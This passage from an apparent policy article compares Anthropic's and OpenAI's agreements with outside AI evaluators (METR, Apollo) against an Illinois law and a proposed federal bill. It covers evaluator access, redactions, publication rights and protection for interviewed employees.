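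The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess but hid how close a call it was. Trade secrecy hardly explains the difference, since a competitor would gain little from learning that Anthropic was unsure. But the uncertainty mattered for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

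Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that review and from METR's study of the acceleration, which was published the same day and was heavily redacted. For the study, METR drew up a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said this work had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so the study does not test the October terms. Under those terms, Anthropic would have to fit each redaction into a defined category. Evidence about what speeds up research does not obviously fall under customer data, privileged advice or model architecture. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator should show whether Anthropic reads the categories narrowly.

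### What a mandate would have settled

The table compares the main contested terms with existing and proposed laws. "FRONTIER" means the July 2026 text of the federal bill, and the entries in its column concern the licensed assessors.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's November agreements | Under a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic chooses | OpenAI chooses | Illinois and FRONTIER: the company still chooses |
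| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Negotiated with each evaluator | Illinois and FRONTIER: what the assessment reasonably requires |
| Publication | No approval needed | OpenAI says it seeks no approval over the full text | Illinois and FRONTIER: the company must publish a redacted report |
| Redactions | Defined categories; METR may object publicly | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect | Illinois: listed grounds, no official review. FRONTIER: an official can review them |
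| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk | Apollo needs confirmation or proof to publish | Illinois: materials only. FRONTIER: access to staff |

A mandate like the one in Illinois would have settled less of the autumn's argument than its supporters might hope. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Governor JB Pritzker signed that law on 6 July, two months before the pledges. The law would let a company forbid its auditor to take notes, which would make METR's present work almost impossible. METR has probably obtained more access and freedom to publish by agreement with Anthropic than the Illinois law would have guaranteed.

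The law works better than contracts when a company is unwilling to give evaluators access. Anthropic's terms bind only Anthropic, and an AI company that never invites METR in never has to negotiate any. The evaluators' leverage in October also came largely from promises that two chief executives had made in public a month earlier, during a surge of attention to AI risk. In a year with less attention, an evaluator that objected to a clause might lose the contract to one that didn't.

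A legal right of access would also have eased a worry that METR described after the Hugging Face investigation, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This would matter much less if companies had to grant access. But a statute that lets the company choose and pay its auditor puts the auditor under financial pressure instead. METR takes no fees, so it would be better placed than most auditors to use a statutory right well.

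Employees have the most to gain from a statute, because a contract between a company and an evaluator does not necessarily protect the people the evaluator interviews. The whistleblower immunity in American trade-secret law covers confidential reports to officials and attorneys, but METR and Apollo are neither. An engineer who tells them something the company considers secret has to rely on the company's permission, and may not know its limits. Congress could extend the immunity to confidential conversations with an authorised evaluator without making them public.
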